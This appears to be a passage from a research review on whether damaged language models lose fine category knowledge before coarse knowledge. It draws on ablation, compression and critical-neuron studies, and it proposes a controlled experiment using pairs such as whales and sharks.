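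For China and Nigeria, the model lost knowledge of the continent along with knowledge of the country. Its top answers for China were European cities, and those for Nigeria were mostly Asian. If knowledge failed one level at a time, the model should have replaced Beijing with another Asian capital and Abuja with another African one. Two countries are too few to support a general conclusion.

The ablations were also targeted, so they don't show which kind of knowledge would fail first under random damage.

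An appendix to the same paper is more suggestive. The team asked the model for the class, order and family of 26 animals, from broadest category to narrowest. They left the results out of the main paper because the model made mistakes. But the module for an animal's class was generally contained in the module for its order, which was contained in the module for its family, so the modules grew as the category became more specific.

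If every feature in a module were necessary, this nesting alone would produce graded specificity. Suppose the class, order and family modules have 10, 20 and 40 features, and random damage destroys each feature with a probability of 5%. The chance that a module survives intact is then 0.95¹⁰ = 60% for class, 0.95²⁰ = 36% for order and 0.95⁴⁰ = 13% for family. The family module could never survive the loss of the class module, because it contains all of the class module's features.

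We don't know whether every feature is necessary. A larger module might have more spare features and so survive damage better than a smaller one. Features that are active together may also have no effect on the answer, and the team did not report ablations comparing the three levels. A useful next step would be to repeat the analysis with animals that the model classifies correctly at every level, and ablate random fractions of the features in each module.

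### Compressed models

People who want to run language models more cheaply also damage them. Pruning removes weights or whole units, and quantisation stores each weight less precisely. Low-rank reduction rewrites a weight matrix as a sum of components, as in singular value decomposition, and removes the weaker ones. People can adjust how severely each method alters the model, and they often apply these methods without retraining it.

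Low-rank reduction looks like a direct test of the toy-network account. In the network with four animals, the weakest modes separated the canary from the robin, so deleting them would remove fine distinctions first. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) removed the weaker components from selected weight matrices of trained language models, without adding data or parameters, and this often significantly improved the models' performance.

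The improvement shows that the weaker components of a real weight matrix don't simply store useful fine knowledge. It doesn't refute the toy account, because each component in the toy network described a pattern across animals and their features, while a component of a single matrix in a language model describes part of one step in a long computation.

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, found a clearer order of loss. Making a model more than 30% smaller significantly reduced its recall of facts from training, but its ability to use information in the prompt largely survived reductions of 60% to 70%. This order held whether they pruned weights or trained a smaller model from scratch, so it is not specific to damage.

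This is a difference between recalling facts and reading the prompt, not between fine and coarse categories, but it could easily make coarse categories seem to outlast fine ones. If a coarse question contains clues to its answer and a fine question doesn't, the coarse score will stay high for longer even if the model loses its stored knowledge of both levels at the same rate. The examples in the prompts about capitals provide this kind of clue.

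Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, found that quantisation usually weakened the recall of facts, especially in the smaller models within a family. But lower precision did not always worsen recall and sometimes improved it, so the number of bits is not a reliable measure of how severe the damage is.

The other warning is that when software enforces the format of answers, correctly formatted answers don't show that a model has kept the general kind of answer while losing the specific one. This applies to the pruned models in *Prune, Don't Merge*. At least 99.9% of their answers to brand and categorisation tasks were in a valid format, so the failures were wrong answers rather than gibberish, but the software enforced that format.

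Evidence from retrained models is even more limited. In an appendix to their study of relearning, Lo and colleagues pruned half of the neurons most strongly linked to the USA, Mexico and Canada from DistilBERT, and then retrained it. Neurons responded again to the broader concept that the three countries share, but only weakly, and the response shifted from the sixth layer towards the fifth. The team didn't test the model's answers, and the results don't compare the recovery of the broad concept with that of the individual countries, so they don't test the prediction that retraining widens the gap between coarse and fine knowledge.

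### A few neurons can destroy everything

The main contrary evidence comes from experiments in which everything fails together, so no order is visible. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched each of 21 models for the smallest set of neurons whose loss would ruin it. They added noise to the input text's vectors, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them starting with the most affected until perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons, depending on the model. The table gives perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles.

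| Model | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3,860,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

(The paper's abstract connects the most extreme rise with a 72-billion-parameter model, but its own results show that it occurred in Gemma-7B.)

Three of the largest models then scored exactly zero on all seven further benchmarks. One was GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each. Random guessing would score about 25% on it, so correcting for chance would make the models' scores negative. A score of zero means the models no longer produced usable answers, so we can't tell what knowledge remained.

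These neurons probably don't store the models' knowledge. Most were values that MLPs add to the residual stream, and the search favoured neurons whose activations change by large amounts, so it may have found the kind of outliers that complicate the evidence for a language network. If the models still worked when the same neurons were set to their average values, spoofing would explain most of the collapse.

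Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, found the same kind of collapse in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes pictures. They ranked neurons by activation and zeroed them one by one. Zeroing five neurons at one location in the MLPs ruined the descriptions of all ten kinds of object, including dogs, apples, cars and cups. At another location, four were enough. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect.

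InstructBLIP, another model of similar size, was much more robust. At the second point in its MLPs, it took about 1,000 ablated neurons to ruin descriptions of cars, 2,400 for dogs and 14,400 for trains. These differences don't separate living things from man-made ones, and they show when the whole output collapses rather than when the model loses a category.

Lu and colleagues describe two stages in this collapse. In the first, the descriptions matched the pictures less and less well while perplexity stayed stable. In the second, perplexity jumped. The team suggests that the models kept most of their comprehension during the first stage, in which case coarse knowledge might have survived. But by the end of that stage, LLaVA's score for matching the picture had fallen from 31 to 21, and the team treats scores below 22 as no better than pairing texts and pictures at random. The evidence that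 the model could still recognize what the pictures showed is therefore weak.

### When loss is gradual and when it is sudden

Gradual loss and sudden collapse can occur in the same model. When Qin and colleagues zeroed up to 1,000 random neurons in three large models, perplexity rose gradually. Which one occurs depends mainly on how far the damage moves the model's vectors compared with the distances between categories.

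Random damage usually makes many small changes that partly cancel out. If each ablated unit moves a vector by a similar amount in a random direction, the total movement grows with the square root of the number of units, so ablating four times as many units only doubles it. A researcher who increases the damage gradually can therefore observe levels at which the model confuses a canary with a robin but not an animal with a tool.

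Removing a critical neuron can skip the levels of damage at which fine distinctions fail much more often than coarse ones. In the example with three axes, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 often caused confusion between canaries and robins but hardly ever between animals and tools. If removing one more neuron raised the standard deviation to 20, the error rates would jump to 49% for canaries and robins and 46% for animals and tools. Both distinctions would seem to fail at once, even though milder damage of the same kind would have clearly shown the fine one failing first.

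A sudden collapse therefore shows that the researcher went from too little damage to too much in one step, and is not strong evidence against graded specificity. Reducing the critical neurons' activations to, say, 90%, 80% and 70% of normal might reveal what happens in between. Qin and colleagues tried partial reductions and found that complete removal did the most harm, but they were looking for the largest overall effect and did not test categories.

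The length of the answer also affects how severe the damage looks. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so mistakes can build up. If each token has a 95% chance of being right, a 20-token answer has a 36% chance of containing no errors. If the chance per token falls to 80%, the chance for the whole answer falls to 1%. A moderate decline in each prediction can therefore look like a complete collapse unless the test uses one-word answers.

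Conversely, averaging can make sudden failures look gradual. Suppose a model collapses only when a lesion removes all three of its critical neurons. A random lesion has a 12.5% chance of removing all three if it covers half of the units (0.5³), a 51% chance if it covers 80%, and a 73% chance if it covers 90%. Average performance over many lesions therefore declines smoothly, even though each lesioned model either works or has collapsed. The curves that Yang and colleagues plot against severity average over 40 layers and 50 random draws, and some of those layers fail gradually while others fail abruptly.

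The results also depend on the kind of lesion. In an earlier comparison with 81 patients, Yang and colleagues found that noise matched 80.7% of them in at least six categories, compared with 56.2% and 54.2% for two versions of zeroing. They attribute this to noise leaving units partly working, which allows more intermediate errors. A study that only zeroes units could skip the range where near misses are most common.

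### An experiment that would decide the matter

The main difficulty is separating a category's level from the similarity of its members. Most pairs on opposite sides of a coarse boundary, such as canaries and hammers, are also very different. A decisive test needs pairs that break this pattern, such as whales and sharks, which look alike but belong to different classes of animal, and penguins and hummingbirds, which are both birds but have little else in common.

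| | Similar pair | Dissimilar pair |
|---|---|---|
| Different categories | Whale and shark: lungs or gills? | Canary and hammer: wings or a handle? |
| Same category | Canary and robin: yellow or red? | Penguin and hummingbird: swims or hovers? |

Each question names one member of the pair and offers two features without stating the category, as in "Does a whale have lungs or gills?" The options should be single tokens of similar frequency, presented in both orders. The researcher should measure how similar the members of each pair are in the middle layers of the intact model, since the model may represent whales and sharks as less similar than people judge them to be.

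Within each column, the researcher would also need to choose coarse and fine questions on which the intact model prefers the right answer by the same margin in log-probability. The margins should not be matched between the similar and dissimilar columns, because similarity may make a distinction fragile by reducing the margin.

The experiment should include five kinds of damage:

- Ablation of random units, with both zero and mean replacement.
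- Random noise added to the weights.
- Removal of the directions that separate coarse and fine categories, one level at a time.
- Gradual weakening of the critical neurons.
- Pruning of random units, followed by retraining on ordinary text or, to rule out unequal practice, on text that mentions both levels equally often.

Ablating single directions checks the test itself. If the test works, removing a coarse direction should harm the coarse questions more, and removing a fine one should harm the fine questions more. *AI Engram* (2026), an experiment on an image classifier, is a useful precedent. It used pictures from 20 broad classes, each with five narrow ones, such as maple and oak within trees. Ablating one narrow class lowered accuracy on others in the same broad class by 0.80 points on average, and barely affected the rest. This shows that an ablation can remove one category while largely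 sparing its neighbours, at least in an image model. A further test would check whether the damaged network mistakes maples for oaks or for something unrelated, such as dolphins.

For the other kinds of damage, the researcher should compare results at equal losses of overall performance rather than equal shares of ablated units. *Too Big to Fail* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) found that larger GPT-2 models needed a disproportionately larger share of their attention heads masked to show a similar decline. Removing 20% of the heads could therefore damage one model severely and another only mildly. A practical approach would be to compare models when they have kept 90%, 80%, 70% and so on of their corrected score, with at least 50 random lesions at each step and a separate curve for each lesion.

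The number of questions also matters. When a model gets 75% of 200 two-option questions right, its corrected score is 50% with a standard error of 6.1 points. The standard error of the gap between two such sets is 8.7 points, large enough to hide a 10-point difference. With 1,000 questions in each set, this error falls to 3.9 points.

The main explanations predict different results:

| What determines the order | Frozen model with random damage | Pruned and retrained model |
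|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Similar pairs fail first, whether or not they share a category | Similar pairs still fail first |
| Level in the taxonomy | Pairs in the same category fail first, even when both columns are equally similar | Pairs in the same category still fail first |
| Relearning | Little difference between levels | Pairs in the same category fail clearly earlier |
| Shared critical units | All four pairs fail together, even when the damage increases in small steps | All four recover together, or not at all |

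Similarity and relearning could both contribute, in which case a small gap between the levels in the frozen model would widen after retraining.

The researcher should use the free-naming test alongside these two-option questions, because it can show when a damaged model answers "bird" where it once answered "canary". The researcher would score each answer by its place in the taxonomy and compare the results with shuffled answers at the same severity of damage.

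The most informative part of the design compares how well the model tells whales from sharks with how well it tells penguins from hummingbirds. If random damage makes the model confuse whales with sharks first, it has lost a coarse distinction before a fine one. That would mean coarse distinctions usually last longer because members of different coarse categories have less in common, not because the categories are coarse. Patients with semantic dementia did something similar when they could still tell fruits from animals but no longer sorted them as living things.
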